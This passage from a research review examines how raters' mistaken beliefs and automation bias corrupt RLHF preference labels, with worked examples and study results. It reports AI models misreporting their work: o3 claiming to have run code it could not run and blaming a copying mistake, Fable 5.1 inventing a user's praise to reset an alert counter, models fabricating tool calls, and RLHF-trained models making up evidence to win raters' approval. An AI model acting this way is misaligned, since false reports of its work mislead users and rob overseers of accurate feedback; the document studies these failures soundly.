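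Empathy and manipulation are mostly about a chatbot's motives, and a manipulative chatbot could be very capable. The effectiveness ratings are therefore this study's closest measure of what people believe the chatbot can do, but people gave them after the conversation, so they mix expectation with experience. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) studied beliefs about what a model is like more directly and found that describing a model as a companion changes them.

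### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts who use AI for hours on their own work judge it well. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

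The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% saving and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

These developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, both with and without AI, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. They did each task only once, either with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. That may be why experience didn't correct their view of AI.

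The slowdown is uncertain. METR's 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a method suited to so few developers and got an interval from −0.2% to 41.6%, which barely includes zero. The misjudgment is more certain, because a 20% saving is far outside both intervals.

A much larger experiment found a similar error on small tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or summarizing an article. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked 401 people to predict how long such tasks would take, and timed another 836 who did them alone or with GPT-4o. Predictions for working alone were accurate to within about three seconds on average. Working with AI took almost a minute longer than people predicted. They expected AI to save them 68 seconds, but expected help from a highly intelligent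 person to save them only 17.

AI made the tasks feel easier, lowering reported effort by 0.6 points on a 7-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake saved effort for saved time. The developers in METR's study may have made the same mistake. People with more AI experience did not predict more accurately. But the people making predictions did not use the study's chatbot, and may have had a faster or better one in mind.

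People can also misjudge their own use of AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use it to think of another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did so when they had the chance.

Time saved is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, since it also depends on the user. A developer could overestimate the time saved and still know exactly which bugs the model can fix. Even so, these results suggest that people who use a model regularly can be wrong about what it can do.

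### Beliefs that go out of date

The developers in METR's trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Someone who learned from the trial that AI slows experienced developers down could have been right in early 2025 but out of date a year later.

METR (2026) tried to measure the change with a second trial of 57 developers, which began in August 2025. For the ten who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. The data therefore excluded the developers with the highest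 opinion of AI and the tasks on which developers expected it to help most.

Surveys rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which can be wrong. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about METR's first trial, in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR tentatively thinks this knowledge made its staff's answers more accurate, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected.

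Newer models have again become more capable. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

A correct belief about what AI can do can become outdated within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

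Suppose a rater in November still holds the March belief, which was correct at the time, and has to choose between a model that attempts such a puzzle and one that gives up. As in the lorry example, success is worth +1, failure −1 and giving up 0. If we treat the scores as success rates, the attempt is worth about +0.41, but the rater values it at −0.98. This rater will prefer the attempt 27% of the time, while someone with an up-to-date belief would prefer it 60% of the time.

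Specialists also find it difficult to keep up with what models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A rater who relies on the latest benchmark score can also overestimate a model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities.

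## Rating answers whose claims the rater cannot check

A rater comparing two chatbot answers usually sees only text. If one answer includes the sentence "I ran the code and it works", that sentence looks the same whether or not the model ran anything. The rater has to rely on a belief about whether the model can run code, and people's beliefs about chatbots are often wrong.

### "I ran the code"

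Suppose a user asks whether a program works. One answer is "I ran the code and it works". The other explains that the model has no tool for running code and describes how the user can test the program. The first answer is worth 1 point to the rater if the report is true and −2 if it is false, because the user may then rely on an untested program. The second answer is worth 0.3.

Let p be the rater's estimate of the chance that the model has a code tool. If we assume that a model with the tool would really have used it, the first answer is worth

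p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

This is more than 0.3 when p is above 2.3/3, or about 77%. The table puts the values into the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Believed chance of a tool | Value of "I ran the code" | Chance the rater prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.00 | 9% |
| 5% | −1.85 | 10% |
| 50% | −0.50 | 31% |
| 77% | +0.31 | 50% |
| 95% | +0.85 | 63% |
| 100% | +1.00 | 67% |

If the model has no tool, a rater who knows this picks the false claim 9% of the time, while a rater who is 95% sure there is a tool picks it 63% of the time. A model that learns from the second rater will report runs that never happened, and each false report is 2.3 points worse than the modest answer.

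Now suppose the model does have the tool and did run the code. The modest answer is wrong about the model's abilities but still harmless, so we leave it at 0.3. A rater who knows about the tool prefers the true report 67% of the time. A rater who is 95% sure that chatbots can't run code takes the report for a lie and prefers it only 10% of the time. Training on that rater's choices teaches the model to stop reporting its tests, and perhaps to stop running them.

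A model that has a tool may still falsely claim to have used it. If a rater is 90% sure that the tool exists, and thinks that a model with the tool tells the truth about using it 85% of the time, the rater puts the chance that the model really used it at 76.5%, which is just too low to prefer the answer that claims it did.

Correct beliefs among raters may not be enough either, because the reward model also needs information about the tool. Suppose 80% of the "I ran the code" answers in the training data come from sessions with a code tool, and every rater knows which sessions those are. They prefer the claim 67% of the time when it is true and 9% of the time when it is false, or 55% of the time overall. A reward model given only the question and the answers will therefore rank the claim above the modest answer even in sessions with no tool. Developers can avoid this by adding the list of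 available tools to the reward model's input.

### The actions o3 invented

Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without giving it a code tool. The model often claimed to have run Python anyway, according to *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which the nonprofit research lab Transluce published in April 2025. When a user asked for a large prime number, o3 gave one and said that it had tested it. The number was not prime, and when the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

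The Transluce researchers also had another AI model play the user in many conversations, and searched the transcripts for actions the tested models falsely claimed to have taken. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models were more likely than its GPT-series models to claim falsely that they had used a code tool. Because the researchers were looking for such cases, their results do not show how often ordinary users would have encountered them.

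The researchers could not inspect o3's training, so their explanations of this behavior are hypotheses. One is that people or automated graders rewarded claims about tools without being able to check them, as in the example above. Another is that training rewarded correct final answers and gave no credit for admitting that a task was impossible. OpenAI may also have trained o3 mostly with tools, so that it acted as if it had them even when it didn't. Finally, o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it may have made up a plausible explanation.

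Some of o3's false claims do not look like attempts to please anyone. It told one user that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. Few raters would prefer a model because it took longer to read. A person given the same documents might truthfully say they had needed a weekend, so o3 may have been imitating how people write about their work.

Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that difficult requests like this often reveal intentional deception in the model's written reasoning. They suggest a further possible cause, deliberative alignment, which is OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules, but they also propose other explanations and experiments to tell them apart. In deliberative alignment, an AI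 judge grades many of the answers without seeing the reasoning behind them. If this method causes the false claims, some of the mistaken ratings come from an AI judge rather than a person.

### False claims in newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two tests for this behaviour. The first uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports about the model's work, including which tools it had and what it had verified. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but no search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage deception in its own products, and says the coding results do not show how often misreporting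 happens in normal use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an automated classifier that flagged training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that all the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. In one failure during internal use, Fable 5.1 had the job of counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

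Models fabricate much more often when a test deliberately withholds a tool. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts that called for tools they did not have, such as ones for running a command or reading a file. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 61.8%, so a more capable model is not always more honest about its tools. Earlier models often printed a made-up tool call followed by a made-up result. A rater who did not know what a real tool call looks like would see this as proof that the tool existed.

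Many models now have code and search tools and use them. A rater who learned from o3 to distrust any claim to have run code may now mark down true reports.

### Labels that assume what the model knows

A rater can be wrong about what a model knows, as well as about what tools it has. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the consequences in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, a 2023 talk at Berkeley. His argument begins with the first phase of training, in which people write example answers for the model to imitate.

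A person writing an example answer to train a model can't choose the right one without knowing whether the model has already learned the relevant fact. Suppose the question is when a certain bridge opened, and the person knows it was 1932. An example giving that date teaches the model to state what it has learned if it already has the fact, but otherwise teaches it to produce a date whether or not it has learned one. If the person writes "I don't know" and the model has learned the date, the example teaches it to withhold an answer it could have given.

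Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning with a reward that punishes confident mistakes. Suppose a right date earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses an average of 0.4 points by guessing, so it should say "I don't know". With a 90% chance it gains an average of 0.8, so it should answer. The person giving the points needs to know the right date but doesn't need any belief about what the model knows. Over many questions, the model can learn to match its answers to its own uncertainty.

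This stops working when the rater cannot check the date. A rater who thinks the model knows such things 80% of the time values its guess at +0.6 and will find "I don't know" evasive, which teaches the model to guess. If the rater instead thinks the figure is 20%, the same guess is worth −0.6 to them, and they will teach the model to hedge even when it is almost certain.

Later experiments support the imitation part of the argument. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model on different mixtures of familiar and new facts. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had previously gotten right. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) varied the answers paired with unfamiliar questions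 in the training data. The model's answers to other unfamiliar questions resembled those in the training examples, so a model trained on answers that admitted ignorance gave similar answers itself.

In these experiments, researchers tested which questions the model could already answer, for instance by asking each one many times before training. Developers can do the same, which is more reliable than asking the people who write examples to guess what the model can answer. But the experiments do not show how often those people guess wrong.

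The evidence for the remedy is more mixed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured how often OpenAI's models made things up on tasks where the answer should come only from the text provided. The original GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. Training on example answers cut this to 8%, but after RLHF it was 17%, even though raters preferred the RLHF model overall. A rater could have checked these answers against the text, so ignorance of what the model knew is not an obvious cause. One difficulty is that a rater who always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one makes the same choice whether the mistake is trivial or dangerous, so these choices do not directly record how bad a mistake is.

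Some current tests use the scoring rule from the bridge example. On AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory, a right answer counts +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1's net score of 0.57 was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. A rater who couldn't check the answers might well have thought the newer model knew more.

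### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied raters who had too little time to check answers. The raters had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct program. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the passage questions and 18.3 points on the programs. After training, the models sometimes made up evidence for a wrong answer, or wrote programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read.

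Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reviewed the study's code and argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they no longer found evidence that RLHF had taught the model to mislead people. The size of the original effect is therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, though the mechanism is still plausible.

Raters who cannot check an answer's claims may still have accurate beliefs about the model. We can distinguish this problem from mistaken beliefs by imagining that raters are told the truth about the model. If they learn that it has no code tool, they can reject every claim that it ran code. If they learn that it gets half of questions right, they will be more cautious, but they still can't tell which answers are wrong.

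Training can give false beliefs to raters who cannot check a model's answers. Suppose a model is right half the time, and that 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones look polished. A rater who has learned this pattern correctly estimates that a polished answer has a 67% chance of being right, and approves it. Training then rewards polish until 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones have it. A polished answer now has only a 53% chance of being right, but a rater who has not noticed the change still estimates 67%. The share of answers that the rater approves has risen from 60% to 85%, though the model is still right half the time.

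This rater's belief about the model was accurate at first, but it became false because training acted on the feature the rater relied on. Teaching raters about the model only once, before they start work, would not prevent this, because training would change the model after the lesson.

### How many bad labels go unnoticed

A reward model fitted to misleading ratings may not do visibly badly in a developer's tests, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences, after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on up to half of the pairs. The two models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

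The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, or how often it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it was still above 61%. But the reward margin, the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, shrank much sooner. The small model's margin had halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 32.6% were.

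The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first of two answers, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 points. If 16.3% of the labels then flip at random, the share falls to 70% and the gap to 0.86. If 32.6% flip, the share falls to 60% and the gap to 0.42. The first answer stays ahead until half the labels are wrong, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead.

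A smaller margin is not always harmful. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the model learns less from the ratings. Wu therefore tested whether the reward models could still pick good answers. For each of 200 prompts, another model wrote 64 answers, and the reward models chose the best from samples of different sizes. A reward model trained on clean labels then scored the choices. The more labels Wu had corrupted, the less the choices improved as the samples grew. At 50% they did not improve, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. But even that reward model gave its own choices higher and higher scores as the samples grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the choices were steadily improving.

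The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the small model's preference flipped on 40% of pairs, compared with only 23% when the 30% with the largest margins were swapped. This is a concern because a slightly false belief changes close decisions first, as in the lorry example.

None of Wu's swaps came from a false belief, though, and accuracy may be even less sensitive to errors that do. Suppose 4% of the pairs in a dataset contain a claim about tools, and a shared false belief leads raters to choose the wrong answer in all of them. A reward model that copies their mistakes loses at most 4 points of accuracy when tested against correct labels. But developers normally test reward models on other ratings from the same pool of people. Those ratings contain the same mistake, so copying it counts as correct and the measured accuracy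 doesn't fall.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal the problem either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers. On four trials each, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many justified the wrong answer by citing its content. The page did not show the two answers side by side, so poor memory for unfamiliar text probably explains part of this. Still, raters who defend answers they rejected may not reliably report the beliefs behind their actual choices.

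### Instructions to raters

One way to prevent false beliefs about a model's tools is to tell raters which tools it has. DeepMind did something like this for its chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Raters judged whether Sparrow had broken any of a list of rules, one of which was that it must not claim to take actions in the real world. The rule described Sparrow as an AI that could only converse, although it could look up answers as one would with a search engine. A rater who had read this would know that if Sparrow said "I ran the code", the claim was false.

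One fixed sentence was enough because Sparrow's abilities did not change. A current model may have a code tool in one session but not in the next, so raters would need the list of tools for each conversation, and preferably a record of what the model did with them.

Outsiders can rarely find out whether raters get this information. The passage on crowd workers in Anthropic's September system card says that they choose between answers and test for safety, and it covers their pay and working conditions, but it does not describe what they learn about the model's tools. According to Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

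Available preference datasets omit most of what researchers would need to look for raters' false beliefs afterwards. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) list what a typical dataset contains: the prompt, the candidate answers, the choice, often the time and sometimes a rater identifier. It usually doesn't record what the rater had seen before or how long they had been working. The two authors hypothesize, without new data, that stress and tiredness may change ratings. The same missing information makes it hard to study raters' beliefs about what the model can do. If two raters disagree about an answer that says "I ran the code", such a dataset doesn't show whether they want different things or just disagree about whether the model has a tool for running code.

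Neither Wu nor the researchers who studied beliefs about chatbots and self-driving cars tested how real raters' measured beliefs affect a reward model. A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could ask raters how likely a model is to have a code tool, tell a random half of them whether it does, and have everyone rate the same answers. They could then train one reward model on each half's choices and compare the scores the two reward models give to "I ran the code" when the rated model has no code tool.

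## Automation bias: reviewers who check less because they trust more

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking because people believe the machine is reliable. It can lead raters to leave an answer unchecked even when they have the time and knowledge to check it. Psychologists first described the bias in aviation, where pilots supervise equipment that rarely fails, and later found it among doctors who use computer advice.

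### Omission, commission and attention

People who supervise a machine can miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission) or follow the machine's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong (an error of commission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick produced both kinds of error in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that usually alerted them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Some students also followed instructions from the aid that the gauges contradicted.

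Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed such experiments and traced both kinds of error largely to attention. Complacency, or poor monitoring of an automatic system, appears when people's manual tasks compete with the monitoring. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engines. They noticed 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept changing. When watching the engines was their only job, they noticed nearly all the failures. Parasuraman and Manzey found the same problems in experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

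Raters judging a long answer may also have to divide their attention between its tone, its structure, whether it follows the instructions and whether each fact is right. If the facts have been right all morning, it is easy to skip checking them.

### After a visible mistake

People often expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a mistake can turn their trust into distrust. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with advice from an automatic detector. At first the students considered the detector trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who heard why it might make errors trusted it and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

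Trust in language models often seems to survive their mistakes. In a survey of users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% said that encountering made-up answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known that models make things up, and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example.

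Experiments that measure behaviour also find that trust persists. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were unsure of their own answers let a consistently unhelpful model persuade them 61% of the time. The figure fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when people were very confident beforehand and feedback showed them that the model was unhelpful. On the final trials of the conditions without feedback, models changed the minds of initially unsure people 89% of the time and of initially confident people 44% of the time.

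Perhaps the soldier detector's mistakes were easier to notice than mistakes in a fluent answer. That may also be why the oversold language models kept their higher ratings.

### Doctors given faulty advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

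| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the advice was wrong. The table compares correct advice with incorrect advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. Users might also stop trusting a product that was wrong on 30% of cases in ordinary practice.

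Doctors with general training in AI can still show automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's recommendations. Doctors offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, while those offered error-free recommendations scored 85%. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Part of the gap also reflects the loss of good advice on three cases rather than doctors being misled by bad advice.

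In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. Doctors gave up their correct answer in 17 of these (35%). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the system's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The sources may have misled them, or doctors who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, since the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. Explanations are not a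 reliable safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, and the AI's advice led them to correct a mistake in only 29. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), doctors adopted a harmful error in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings,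 so the rate was about 10% when the AI was wrong. By the same two measures, the rate for Chanda and colleagues' doctors is 2% of all decisions and 35% of those in which the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong.

Harm as a share of all decisions may be more useful to a hospital, but the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept matters more for training, because it determines how often the system's mistakes go unpenalized.

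Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that doctors keep thinking for themselves. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared notes by specialists who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by specialists who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the specialists were not copying the chatbot. The comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

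### Labels that a machine suggests

Annotation is closer to raters' work than medicine is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label quotes from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines or unmet needs. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. For each quote in the main dataset, the researchers counted a label as the crowd's choice if at least three of five people applied it.

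Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, it chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the page displayed them. One display identified the suggestions as coming from AI, and people still adopted most of them. People with suggestions did not work faster or fail attention checks more often, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. The same GPT-4 answers had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The themes were partly a matter of opinion, so we can't say how many of the new labels were mistakes. But agreement among annotators would not have revealed any mistakes, because seeing the same suggestions raised the share of labels on which all five agreed with GPT-4 from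 8% to between 28% and 38%.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an "AI" had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures and planted the errors. People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

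A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to linking people's prior beliefs with the quality of their labels. But the survey measured general attitudes, not beliefs about how reliable this system was, and sceptical people may be more careful for other reasons.

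Beck and colleagues also tried to change how people checked. Half the annotators saw three wrong figures first, and the rest saw three correct ones. This made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the remaining seven, perhaps because they already had firm views about AI or because they judged each figure on its own. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference either. Annotators rejected fewer figures when asked to supply the correct value for each one they rejected, so even a little extra work can discourage raters from reporting errors.

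### What less checking does to a reward

Suppose a rater approves or rejects single answers. The rater checks a share c of them, catches a share d of the errors in those, and approves everything else. Then

share of wrong answers approved = 1 − c × d

A trusting rater who checks 20% of answers and catches 80% of the errors in them will approve 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 84% of wrong answers. A distrustful rater who checks 80% of answers and catches the same share of errors will approve 36%. If each approval is worth 1 point and raters approve every right answer, a right answer scores on average only 0.16 points more than a wrong one with the trusting rater, and 0.64 points more with the distrustful one.

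More checking helps only with errors the rater can recognise. If the catch rate is 31%, as it was for the reporting rules, the distrustful rater still approves 75% of wrong answers.

Now suppose the distrustful rater recently caught the model in an embarrassing mistake and has become too strict. This rater rejects 30% of the right answers they check because some detail is hard to confirm, so the share of right answers approved falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 76%. Suppose also that both raters approve an honest "I don't know" 80% of the time. The table shows how often each rater would approve an attempted answer.

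| Chance the model is right | Trusting rater | Distrustful rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 36% |
| 30% | 89% | 48% |
| 90% | 98% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 76% |

With the trusting rater, an attempt always scores higher than the 80% for "I don't know", even when the model has no chance of being right, while with the distrustful rater it never does, even when the model is certain to be right. The first rater's feedback therefore trains the model to always attempt an answer, and the second's trains it to always say "I don't know", regardless of how likely it is to be right.

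Raters may also check less as the model improves. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong answers, and raters approve everything else. Early in training, 200 of every 1,000 answers are wrong and raters check 80% of answers, so they approve 72 wrong ones. Later, only 50 are wrong, but raters check 20% and approve 42. The developer sees fewer wrong answers approved, but if each approval earns one point, the average reward advantage of a right answer over a wrong one has fallen from 0.64 to 0.16 points. Training therefore does much less to remove the remaining errors.

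The raters in this example need not have any false beliefs. Someone who correctly thinks that 95% of answers are right may decide that checking most of them is a waste of time. An accurate belief about the machine would have corrected the ratings in the lorry and vacuum cleaner examples, but here it could be why the rater stops checking.

### From advice to preference labels

A doctor who stops thinking about a case can accept the machine's answer, but a rater comparing two answers from the same model can't choose between them by trusting the model. If only one answer is wrong and the rater doesn't notice the error, the choice depends on something other than correctness.

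If that something else is no better than a coin toss, the right answer wins with probability cd + (1 − cd)/2, which is 58% for the trusting rater and 82% for the distrustful one. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these probabilities correspond to leads of 0.32 and 1.52 points. So the trusting rater's labels are weaker but still favor the right answer on average, and more of them would help.

But raters who miss the error may not split evenly between the two answers. If the wrong answer is more polished and they choose it 65% of the time, the right answer wins only 45% of the trusting rater's comparisons, while it still wins 77% of the distrustful rater's. More labels from the trusting rater would not help, as with the owners who did not know about the hardwood.

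When a rater compares two answers, a general distrust of the model lowers the rater's opinion of both equally, so distrust biases the label only if it affects one answer more than the other. For example, a rater who once caught the model inventing a source may now mark down whichever answer cites sources, even if the sources are real.

None of these experiments on doctors and annotators used pairwise preference labels, so we can't assume their error rates apply to preference labeling. The experiments are more directly relevant when developers give raters an AI assistant that comments on the answers, because raters can then accept its verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

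*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested such assistants on a realistic rating task, in which people judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Across all 1,918 sentences, a specially trained AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human vote did better, at 71.3% against the AI's 60.5%. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy.

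The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the 280 difficult sentences. When the assistant showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations from them, people did better if its hidden verdict was right and no worse if it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that people got about 85% of the difficult sentences right.

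As the raters got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the assistants that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters would need to test it again once those raters have some experience.

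## Recovering the goal from choices made under false beliefs about the future

More careful checking cannot correct a mistake about what happens after a clip ends, because there is nothing to check yet. GeReL, the algorithm from the coffee robot study, dealt with such mistakes by estimating all the rater's beliefs about the robot along with the rater's goals. Marklund and Van Roy's simpler method estimates only how well the rater expects things to go from each point onwards, and keeps that forecast separate from the rewards for the steps shown.

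### A treasure and an imaginary shortcut

In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. In the first clip, the robot moves one square left, to the edge of the grid. In the second, it moves two squares right, towards the treasure. A rater who understands the grid will prefer the second clip. But suppose the rater wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The left edge then seems to be next to the treasure, and the rater prefers the first clip.

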